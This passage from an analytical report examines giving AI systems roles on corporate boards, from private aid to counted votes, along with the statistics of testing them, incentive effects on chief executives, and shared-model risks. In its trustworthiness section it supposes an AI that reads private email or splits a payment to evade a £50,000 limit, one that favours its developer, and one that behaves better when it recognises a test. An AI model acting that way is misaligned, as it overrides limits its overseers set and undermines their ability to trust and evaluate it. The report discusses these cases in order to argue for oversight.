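The present rule also creates a problem when an AI's vote is decisive. Suppose a board has six people and an AI, and the people split three to three on an acquisition. If the AI votes in favour, the company makes an acquisition that half of the people opposed, and the member that decided it bears no responsibility. Samruk-Kazyna's board had this composition from late September to December 2025, although no such split is known to have occurred.

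Using AI for advice raises fewer difficulties. Bana and Julka report that some legal scholars want boards to treat AI's output like advice from an outside expert. Directors don't have to be able to explain everything about how the system works, but they are responsible for how the company chooses, tests and uses it, and they have to question its answers. They can't defend themselves against a negligence claim by saying they followed its advice. British law treats human advice in much the same way.

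VITAL's veto is harder to classify. The directors of Deep Knowledge Ventures never let VITAL approve an investment, but they agreed in advance to reject any that it did not support. If they stopped thinking about those cases, they had in effect delegated the decision to refuse, but VITAL was closer to a trusted adviser if they discussed each one and could drop the agreement when they chose.

The law could also push boards towards AI. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, asks whether courts will start to judge directors by what they could have found out with the tools available. A director who missed a contradiction between two reports might once have pleaded lack of time, but that excuse is weaker if an AI would have found the contradiction in a minute. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards and would benefit from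 such a standard, but the argument doesn't depend on that commercial interest. The possibility of such a standard gives cautious directors a legal reason to use AI as an adviser, though the rule that directors must be human still discourages them from letting it vote.

### What surveys show about directors and executives

Many of the figures on AI in boardrooms come from companies that sell AI or board software. In a survey by Board Intelligence, 49 percent of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should keep making as AI improves. Birchall puts the sample at more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs. A random sample of 400 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, but a software company's contacts may be more interested in AI than other directors are. "Actively reviewing" could also mean anything from a formal policy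 project to a single informal discussion.

Chief executives are more enthusiastic. In a 2025 Harris Poll survey for Dataiku, which sells AI software, 94 percent of more than 500 chief executives thought AI could give advice at least as good as that of one or more of their directors. This is a low standard, because AI would only have to match the board's weakest member. Many directors in PwC's survey also thought little of a colleague's contribution, so the chief executives' answers may reflect a low opinion of one director as much as a high opinion of AI.

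Chief executives also have an interest in whether AI replaces directors, because directors supervise them. Brian Stafford, who runs the board-software company Diligent, described the company's board bot to a chief executive who said he would immediately replace a couple of his directors with it. The chief executive asked whether it could cost half as much as a director and said he wanted to make his directors nervous. Birchall reports that he was half joking, but shareholders should be wary of a chief executive who chooses the system that will judge his own performance.

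Bana and Julka cite a study by the software company SAP in which about 74 percent of executives had more confidence in business advice from AI than in advice from colleagues or friends. But a friend may know nothing about the business, so the study doesn't show that the executives would trust AI more than they would trust an experienced director.

Jørgensen reports a July 2026 finding by the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte that nearly half of public companies had not formally enabled or standardised the use of AI in board work, and that most had no AI policy specifically for the board. Yet most of the directors in Diligent's survey had recently used generative AI for board work. The two surveys covered different people and questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that many directors use AI without rules from their board.

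In 2015 the World Economic Forum asked executives and technology experts when various technologies would arrive, and 45 percent expected the first AI director by 2025. Kole, writing in 2024, thought that AI directors had appeared but less often than people had expected. But the survey question, as Axios describes it, was only about the first one. SKAI joined its board three months before the end of 2025, so the 45 percent were right if an unlawful appointment counts. Respondents could be right about the first AI director and still greatly overestimate how common they would be.

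### Why institutions may adopt AI slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI adoption in general will be slow. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. A better model can appear in a few months, but organisations take longer to change how they work. Adoption is slower still in risky fields, because people want evidence of safety and regulators require it.

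Their best-known example is electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor and leaving everything else as it was. The large gains came after they redesigned their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work, which took decades.

A board that only adds an AI summary to its usual papers is like a factory that installs one new motor and changes nothing else. To gain more, the board might have to give the AI access to company records, meet more often and ask different things of managers. Samruk-Kazyna put its AI on the board but did not change the committees, where members examine matters in detail. A faster or more intelligent model would not change how those committees work.

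Many people and companies can also use AI without using it much. Narayanan and Kapoor report that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Bana and Julka say more than three-quarters of companies have deployed AI in at least one area of business. They call the figure recent, but their source is from 2023 and comes from Alteryx, which sells data software. The figure would include a company with one customer service chatbot, even if its directors had never used AI. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial intelligence as a strategic tool* sets a more demanding goal of taking up to 70 percent of decisions with AI support, though even that could mean little if "support" includes summaries that nobody reads.

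The history of AI on boards supports this account less than it seems to. Ten years passed between VITAL and Aiden, but for most of that time AI couldn't have followed a board discussion, so the delay doesn't show that boards were slow. Only the years since about 2023 are a fair test. In that time, AI has improved greatly, while boards have mostly used it as an observer or adviser, or in pilots. This suggests that AI's formal authority does lag behind its ability, though three years is a short time for estimating by how much.

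Some of the delay is also deliberate. Pippa Begg, the chief executive of Board Intelligence, expects that AI could eventually interrupt a meeting to disagree with the directors, but she told Birchall that giving it a formal vote would be "a dangerous leap". Her company sells AI to boards, so reluctance to give AI a vote is unlikely to come only from ignorance of the technology. Freebairn asked how directors could test whether an algorithm's answer is right. Better models won't solve this problem, because boards will still have few results to judge them by.

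### How AI could spread faster than the rules

Directors can use a chatbot at home without their board's permission. McEnteggart knows a director who, since starting to use AI, has been asking questions they would never have asked before. When one director starts using AI, the others have a reason to follow, if only to keep up with the discussion. Almost everyone on a board could be using AI within a few meetings, whereas a change to company law might take years.

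Directors already use AI for more than summaries. Stafford told Birchall that one chief executive has AI play an activist investor, an outside shareholder who pressures the company to change. Stafford also described a director of a company that makes many acquisitions who asks AI to argue against every deal. Executives also rehearse difficult meetings with digital replicas of their colleagues. Any of these uses could change a decision without giving AI formal authority.

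Private use may also pass authority to AI without anyone intending it. If four of seven directors put the same papers into the same model before a meeting, they may arrive with the same opinion and a majority. The discussion might then do little more than confirm the model's answer. Freebairn worries about this kind of groupthink. A board with an official AI observer would at least know that the advice had a single source.

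Competition puts less pressure on boards to adopt AI than on other parts of a company. If AI halves the cost of writing software, competitors will notice within months. But a better board might raise profits only slightly in an ordinary year, and nobody could distinguish that from luck. Companies that let AI guide their boards might do better for a decade before shareholders were sure why.

Competition could spread the use of AI faster through new companies, because their founders don't have to persuade an existing board. In Britain a founder could serve as the one human director the law requires and accept whatever an AI recommended on strategy, hiring and investment. She would breach her duty to use her own judgement, but the breach would be hard to prove, because the company's records would show a human director making lawful decisions. If such companies grew quickly, AI could be running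 many businesses before any legislature allowed an AI director.

Outsiders would have trouble telling how much directors rely on AI. Kole expects companies to be reluctant to disclose how they use it, since many may regard their use as a competitive advantage. Board minutes don't record whether a director asked a chatbot how to vote.

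## How a graded role for AI on a board would work

When directors consult AI in private, it can gain influence that no board has approved. A graded role would put that influence on record. The AI would begin with little authority, gain more only when it met a stated condition, and lose it if it failed another.

The table shows one such sequence. It includes a shadow vote, an uncounted vote that the AI records before the board decides. Boards already use some of these stages, and people have argued in print for others. The conditions for entering and leaving each stage are new to this report, and no board seems to have followed the whole sequence.

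| Stage | Authority | Evidence needed to enter | When to step back | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Private aid | Only what one director gives its answers | Right answers to questions the director can check | The director can't give reasons of her own, or confidential papers leak | The director who used it |
| 2. Analyst to the whole board | Shapes what every director reads | Finds most errors planted in old board papers and invents few | It misses a serious planted error or makes up a figure | The board, and management for the data it supplied |
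| 3. Observer that may object | Can interrupt, and the minutes record its objections | Directors find enough of its trial objections worth discussing | It objects to almost everything or almost nothing | The directors, who record why they overruled it |
| 4. Shadow vote | None, if nobody sees the vote before deciding | Votes the same way when someone rewords the same papers | Directors ask how it voted before they vote | The directors |
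| 5. Narrow delegated decisions | Decides within set limits, and people can reverse the result | A good shadow record on decisions of the same kind | One action outside its limits, or too many reversals | A named executive, supervised by the board |
| 6. One counted vote | The same as one director | Counting its shadow votes would have improved the board's decisions | The decisions it swings turn out worse than the others | The human directors, unless the law changes |
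| 7. More than one vote | The same as several directors | Each system improves the result, and their errors differ | The systems start to vote as a bloc | Unclear, because the people may have lost the vote |

### The advisory stages

Some boards already use the first three stages. The INSEAD Knowledge article draws on 2024 interviews with more than 50 board chairs, vice chairs and committee heads, very few of whom had made AI part of their board work. One Swiss chair ran his board papers through ChatGPT before meetings to get questions to ask. An Austrian chair asked a model, on behalf of the whole board, what might happen after a proposed acquisition. The board decided the deal was too risky, and management has since routinely included such scenarios in its proposals.

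An analyst that serves the whole board needs a stricter test than a private aid, because its mistakes reach every director. INSEAD Knowledge describes a board that approved a health and safety plan based on surveys of the company's own employees. Incidents then fell among those employees but rose at contractors' sites, which the surveys had left out. An AI could have summarised the surveys accurately and still misled the board. Testers should therefore also withhold a relevant document to see whether the analyst requests the missing information.

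International Holding Company's Aiden already works as an observer. Mubadala, a state-owned investment firm in the United Arab Emirates, has pushed its portfolio companies to use an AI called Maia in the same role, according to AI Directory's *Companies test AI advisers for board meetings voting unlikely*. An observer that is allowed to object is useful only if it will disagree with people. INSEAD Knowledge warns that AI often avoids contentious debates, but Joanne McEnteggart told Birchall that it can call out a director who seems to be deciding against the facts. A board could test its own system by giving it old papers that contain a bad proposal and telling it that the chair supports the proposal.

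The law mostly permits these three stages. Bana and Julka write that AI may generally only advise and observe. They want boards to set rules for how directors review, challenge and document the AI's output.

The shadow vote has no exact precedent, but a Dutch chair came close when she asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to re-examine four of her board's conclusions. It confirmed three, and the board debated the fourth more deeply. But an AI that sees the board's conclusion may just agree with it. When a Finnish chair had ChatGPT review the results of a two-day strategy retreat, its recommendations matched the board's. The match made the board more confident, though it was weak evidence that the strategy was right.

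In a proper shadow vote, the AI would vote before the meeting, and somebody would keep its vote sealed until the directors had voted. But the directors then couldn't use the AI's opinion when they most need it. To avoid this, they could record provisional votes, open the AI's vote, and then vote again. The provisional votes would measure the directors' unaided judgement, and the final votes would show whether seeing the AI's opinion improved it.

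A recorded vote also creates a legal risk. If the AI votes against an acquisition that later fails, shareholders may argue that the directors ignored a warning. Directors might protect themselves by giving way whenever the AI objects, which would give it considerable authority even though its vote doesn't count.

### Delegated decisions and counted votes

A board would delegate decisions to an AI before giving it a counted vote, because delegated decisions can be small, frequent and reversible. For example, the AI might choose which suppliers to pay early, up to £50,000 at a time. The World Economic Forum (2026) says a named executive must answer for the consequences of an AI agent's actions, since no company can buy an indemnity for them. Many organisations would have trouble applying this rule. Bernhardt (2026), in *Rebuilding AI Governance to Oversee Agents*, reports that they have no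 way to classify how autonomous their existing agents are.

The power to reverse bad decisions is useful only if somebody notices them. If 5 percent of the AI's decisions are bad and the executive checks 20 at random each month, she has a 64 percent monthly chance of finding at least one bad decision. If she checks only five, the chance falls to 23 percent.

*A Case for Superhuman Governance Using AI*, an essay on using AI to oversee organisations, also recommends delegating gradually, starting with very limited, transparent systems and widening their role as people gain confidence in them. For sensitive actions, it suggests requiring approval from both a person and an AI. A board could use joint approval for decisions too large to delegate.

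Giving AI a counted vote has much less support. INSEAD Knowledge predicts that every board will eventually have an AI member, "perhaps one with a vote", but sets no conditions for the vote. In the Financial Times' *Should your board appoint a bot?*, Valery Yakubovich, who helped run the experiment with an AI board, says even considering an AI vote has so far been taboo. Most countries also require directors to be human, as Kazakhstan's regulator noted when discussing SKAI.

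*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) makes a more developed proposal, which is to train an AI on each shareholder's preferences and let it vote for her. This is a weak precedent for an AI director, because a shareholder may vote as she likes and her AI only has to vote as she would, whereas a director owes the company a judgement about its interests. But the paper also describes AI predicting how shareholders would vote if they had much more time and knowledge, which is closer to what a good director does.

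An AI with one vote on a board would rarely decide the result. Suppose it sits with six people, each of whom independently supports 80 percent of proposals. Its vote decides the result only when the people split three to three, which happens about 8 percent of the time, or about four times a year if the board votes 50 times. An AI observer without a vote would have more power if its objections often changed two directors' minds.

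Giving AI a second vote is hypothetical, but it could add more power than one vote suggests. Suppose a board has seven voting members, and each person is equally likely to vote either way. One AI among six people would decide the result 31 percent of the time. Two copies of one AI that always vote together, among five people, would decide it 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for each person. A board could prevent this imbalance by giving all copies of a model one vote between them and by also requiring a majority of the human directors.

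### How long a shadow vote takes

*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (Gooen, 2025) suggests that AI might help to answer questions such as which public companies should dismiss their chief executives. A commenter replied that a future AI might well answer such questions better than people do, but that this would be tricky to test.

A shadow vote shows how tricky. Suppose a director is right in 70 percent of decisions and the AI in 80 percent, and that each votes on a separate set of decisions. The board accepts the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for how many decisions each must make:

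n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The two sets together come to about 580 decisions. If the board makes 50 decisions a year that somebody can later score as right or wrong, collecting them would take nearly 12 years, plus the time needed to learn how the last ones turned out. Fifty is a generous assumption for a board that meets once a quarter. If the AI were right in 75 percent of decisions instead of 80, the board would need about 1,250 decisions in each set, which would take 50 years.

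### Ways to learn faster

The director and the AI can vote on the same decisions instead of separate ones. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so only their disagreements help show which is better. The time this saves depends on how often they disagree. In every row of the table, the director is right 70 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent.

| Only the AI is right | Only the director is right | Decisions needed | Years at 50 a year |
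|---|---|---|---|
| 24 percent | 14 percent | About 300 | 6 |
| 15 percent | 5 percent | About 155 | 3 |
| 10 percent | Never | About 75 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the AI's and the director's mistakes are independent, and the trial takes about half as long as it would with separate decisions, because every decision tests both. In the last row, the AI is right whenever the director is, so the director has nothing to add and the board learns fastest that the AI is better. It takes much longer to find out which is better when each could correct many of the other's mistakes.

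Several boards could also pool their results. Six boards with 50 decisions each would have 300 after a year. But decisions on one board tend to succeed or fail together, for instance because they depend on the same market. If the results of any two decisions on the same board had a correlation of only 0.05, the usual correction would multiply the number needed by 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. The boards would then need about 1,000 decisions, or a year's worth from about 20 boards. Competitors would be reluctant to share their plans, but an investor like Mubadala could pool results from the companies it owns. Those results would show how the AI compares with directors on average, but the directors on a particular board might be better or worse than that average.

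A board can check some forecasts before it knows how the decision turned out. When it considers a new factory, the directors and the AI could each estimate the chance that the permit will arrive by March, that building costs will stay within 5 percent of the budget, and that the largest customer will renew its contract. Six forecasts for each of 50 decisions a year would give 300 results. These would not be independent, because a late permit could also raise costs. Good forecasters may still choose badly between options.

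Directors can score the AI's reasoning even sooner. Stern lists eight criteria from the INSEAD and Wharton experiment, and assessors can judge two of them, the use of facts and the depth of exploration, straight after a meeting. Such scores are suitable grounds for admitting the AI as an analyst or observer, but weaker grounds for giving it a vote, because a well-argued decision can still be wrong.

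The fastest method is to replay old decisions, since an AI could vote on hundreds of them in a day. The board gives the AI the papers from, say, 2021, asks how it would have voted, and compares the answer with what happened. Bana and Julka report that companies are already exploring similar reviews, which could be especially useful in procurement, investment and supply chains.

But the AI may already know the answers. Suppose its own judgement is right 60 percent of the time, but it has read about the outcomes of half the cases and gets all of those right. If it gets 60 percent of the other half right, it will score 80 percent overall. It will appear better than a director who is right 70 percent of the time, although its judgement is worse.

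Removing the company's name won't fully solve this problem. If the papers propose borrowing heavily at a variable interest rate in 2021, any recent model's training data will show that rates rose sharply the next year. The board could use only decisions made after the training data ends, but there are fewer of those, and most of their results aren't known yet. Replay also can't show how a rejected option would have turned out. It is better for ruling out a bad system than for confirming a good one, because an AI that does badly even with leaked answers isn't ready for more authority.

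### When people and AI do better together

Most of the stages combine human and artificial judgement, so it matters whether the combination is better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Malone told MIT Sloan that this was their most surprising finding.

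The Living Library's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* reports that combinations scored an average of 0.23 standard deviations below the stronger party alone, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical combination would do better than about 41 percent of the stronger party's solo attempts, instead of 50 percent. Publication bias may have affected the result, and the experiments differed considerably in design.

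Combining people with AI worsened results on decision tasks, but worked significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. This favours the early stages, in which AI drafts questions, scenarios and objections, over those in which people and AI vote together. Working together improved on the people's results when they were better than the AI to begin with, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better.

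This is good evidence for part of the overtaking view. It suggests that once AI is better at a kind of decision, human help will on average make those decisions worse, as eventually happened with human-machine teams in chess. But the experiments don't show that this must happen, because they were short, and people could learn when to overrule a system after working with it for years.

The comparison also leaves out that a board doesn't know in advance whether the director or the AI is better. Suppose the director is right 70 percent of the time, and the AI is equally likely to be right 60 or 80 percent of the time. Relying on either one alone gives an average of 70 percent. If they work together and always fall two points short of the better one, they are right 68 percent of the time when the AI is weak and 78 percent when it is strong, for an average of 73. Working together is therefore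 the best choice until the board finds out how good the AI is, even though relying on the better one alone would have been two points more accurate in either case.

People working with AI can also do better than people working alone, even when they don't do better than the AI alone. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, by Daniel Ferreira of the London School of Economics and Jin Li of HKU Business School, cites an experiment with 758 consultants. Those who used GPT-4 finished 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced work of over 40 percent higher quality than those who didn't. For a board that must by law have human directors, comparing people with and without AI may be more useful than comparing them with AI alone.

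Ferreira and Li also cite a theoretical model in which the best order of work depends on whether the last person or system to act corrects more errors than it introduces. In that model, AI is typically best as the final decision-maker, whereas a graded role mostly puts people last. Accountability may justify that order, but the board could lose some accuracy.

### What the chief executive tells the board

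Ferreira and Li's model concerns the chief executive's private use of AI. A board could manage its own AI system perfectly and still learn less about the company, because the chief executive may use AI instead of asking the directors for help.

In the model, a chief executive finds a possible deal and learns whether she can assess it herself. If she can't, she can ask the board, which assesses the deal correctly with probability 1 − η. But asking shows the board that she may not be very able. With probability π, the board is tough enough to replace her for it, and she loses B, the benefit she gets from keeping her job. She earns a bonus, w, if the deal is assessed correctly. She will ask for help only if

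(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B ≥ B

The right side is what she gets by keeping quiet, which is her job without the bonus. Now suppose that she can privately ask an AI, which solves the problems she can't with probability κ. Keeping quiet becomes more attractive, since it is now worth κw + B. She will ask the board only if

π ≤ (1 − η − κ)w / B

Shareholders want the board to hear about problems, so they have to choose directors who are less likely to dismiss a chief executive who asks for help. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the board gives good advice 60 percent of the time. Without AI, the optimal chance of dismissal when she asks for help is 50 percent. With an AI that solves 20 percent of the problems she can't, it falls to 28 percent. If the AI also makes her 50 percent better at solving problems herself, it falls to 23 percent.

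As the AI's success rate approaches the board's 60 percent, the chance of dismissal has to fall to zero. To keep hearing about chief executives' problems, the board would then have to stop replacing weak ones. In this model, AI undermines the board's supervision before it matches the board as an adviser. This happens even though the chief executive still takes her problems to the board, because she could ask the AI instead, and that option forces shareholders to accept a friendlier board.

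Giving the board an AI helps only partly. If it makes the directors better advisers, the chief executive has more reason to consult them, and shareholders can choose a tougher board. But if AI improves the board's advice and the chief executive's private advice equally, the board still becomes less tough, because her bonus falls too and she gains less from asking for help. The company may be better off anyway, since she produces more when AI makes her more capable, but it is worse off when AI only replaces the board's advice.

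The model's most surprising result is that it makes no difference whether the board's AI can discover problems by itself, because shareholders have already given the chief executive enough incentive to report them. Real chief executives sometimes hide things anyway, and an AI that found them could be very useful to directors. The model also assumes a board of one director who can in principle solve any problem, and Ferreira and Li present no data showing that companies behave as it predicts. They expect chief executives' use of AI to lead to less independent boards, fewer dismissals and lower pay, but other changes at a company that adopts AI could hide these effects.

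Even so, the model points to a risk that managers will stop consulting the board early, which tests of the board's AI would miss. A chair could watch for this by recording how early managers bring problems to the board and whether they still ask for advice before they have settled on an answer.

Better-written board papers may hide the change. Ferreira and Li cite a study in which generative AI made the screening of applicants 4 to 9 percent less accurate, because less qualified applicants used it to write like experts. Weak managers could do the same with proposals to the board.

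### Shared errors and deference

Many boards may end up with the same AI adviser, though most discussion of AI directors concerns a single board. Mubadala's use of Maia would put one system in the boardrooms of several companies that share an investor. Within a board, INSEAD Knowledge recommends that directors all start with the same model for a few meetings and then compare their experience. Sharing a model makes training easier but also makes the directors more likely to share a mistake.

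Suppose an investor owns 20 companies, and each has a 5 percent chance of making a serious mistake this year. If the mistakes are independent, the investor should expect about one and will almost certainly see fewer than ten. If all 20 boards follow the same AI model and its faults cause the mistakes, there may be a 95 percent chance of no mistakes and a 5 percent chance of 20. The average is still one, but a single fault could ruin the investor. No board can detect this danger from its own record, so investors or regulators would have to track which boards rely on which models.

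Diligent has launched an "AI Board Member" that can speak as a long-term value investor or a cyber security expert, according to AI Directory. These roles may help directors think of different questions, but they share one underlying model. If that model has misread the accounts, every role may repeat the mistake, and a director who hears the same claim from three of them may take it for independent confirmation.

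Deference to the AI can make human directors useless even when their own judgement is good. *A Case for Superhuman Governance Using AI* warns that people may trust a flawed system too much and become less vigilant than they would have been without it. A board that promotes its AI after each success could make this worse, because directors may see each promotion as evidence that the system is reliable.

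A board could measure how readily its directors defer to the AI by planting bad advice. Once or twice a year, the chair would replace the AI's recommendation with a plausible but wrong one, and reveal the change before the decision took effect. If six of eight directors followed it, the board would know that they were failing to check the AI's advice. It should then reduce the AI's authority, even if the AI had made no mistakes, because the earlier stages depend on people who can catch them. Directors would need to agree to such tests in advance, or they might stop trusting the chair.

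### Trustworthiness as a separate condition

An AI can be very good at its work and still do things that nobody authorised, and a board that judged it only by how often it was right would have no reason to look for them.

Directors might mistake this fault for initiative. An AI assigned to check a supplier's accounts might read executives' private email because it contains useful evidence. One allowed to approve payments of up to £50,000 might split a £200,000 payment into four. Both actions could benefit the company. But the limits exist because directors can't yet judge when the AI is right, and limits give no protection if the AI ignores them whenever it is confident. So one deliberate breach should end its delegated authority, however good its record of decisions.

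Honesty and restraint need much stricter standards than accuracy, because a director who is right 80 percent of the time is valuable but one who is honest only that often is dangerous. *A Case for Superhuman Governance Using AI* suggests aiming for organisations that are 99.99 percent reliable in avoiding lies and corruption. To show with 95 percent confidence that an AI breaks its limits less than once in 10,000 tasks, testers would need about 30,000 tasks without a breach, which would take 600 years at 50 board decisions a year.

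Simulated tasks could supply that many cases quickly, whereas nobody can test a human director 30,000 times. AI is also easier to monitor. The essay points out that a developer can build an AI that records everything it does, while few executives would agree to constant surveillance. But a simulation may leave out the situation that would lead the system to overstep, and a system that recognises a test may behave better in it than on a real board.

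An AI's loyalty is harder to test than whether it stays within limits. Samantha Kappagoda, a director of several investment funds, asked in the Financial Times whether the duty of loyalty and care can be delegated. McEnteggart told Birchall that nobody can vouch that a bot is fit and proper to sit on a board. An AI might, for example, favor its developer when the board is choosing between that developer and a competitor for a large software contract. A human director with a similar tie to a bidder would have to declare an interest and would usually leave the room. The board could apply the same rule to the AI by using another company's model for that decision.

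### Whether fast progress makes the stages useless

The most serious objection to a graded role is that AI may improve faster than a board can test it. If developers release a better model every six months, and a shadow vote on the same decisions takes three years, each model will be replaced before it finishes its trial. If each replacement has to start the trial over, AI could go from much worse than the directors to much better while its vote still doesn't count.

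The board could tie promotion to tests instead of dates. Within days, a new model can search old board papers for planted errors, replay past decisions and complete thousands of simulated tasks. If it passes, it can immediately take over its predecessor's role as an analyst or observer. But replaying decisions becomes less reliable with each new model, because more recent training data is more likely to include how those decisions turned out. The board would need a steady supply of new cases.

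Part of the old model's live record can also carry over to its replacement. A board can run both models on the same papers and compare their votes, without waiting to see how the decisions turn out. If they vote the same way on 95 of 100 decisions, their success rates on those decisions can't differ by more than five percentage points. Directors can then concentrate on the five disagreements. But a much better model has to disagree with its predecessor more often, so the old record becomes less useful the more AI improves.

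A board can also give a system more authority on weaker evidence if it can withdraw that authority later. It might let a new model approve small payments after a month of tests if people can reverse the payments and return to the previous model. This doesn't work for a merger, because nobody can undo it after discovering that the AI was wrong.

Gooen also favours a gradual increase. He would start with an AI about twice as effective as the best human thinkers and use its advice to decide what to do next. He thinks a system 100 times as effective might not be safe, especially if it arrived very quickly without adequate safeguards. He therefore accepts that the gradual approach depends partly on the pace of progress.

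Waiting also leads to more wrong decisions. If the AI is right in 80 percent of decisions and the directors in 70, a board that makes 50 decisions a year gets five more wrong for every year it waits. If the AI improves to 95 percent and the directors stay at 70, the difference rises to between 12 and 13 decisions a year. A company might accept these extra errors for a while to avoid one ruinous mistake, but its shareholders would have more reason to object each year.

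A board may find it hard to take back authority it has given to AI, even if its rules allow it. Directors who have let AI read the board papers for three years may no longer know the company well enough to decide without it, and the chief executive may have reorganised the work around the AI's answers. To preserve its ability to take authority back, a board could choose a few decisions at random each year and make them without AI. It would lose a little accuracy on those decisions, but it would find out whether its directors could still do the job.
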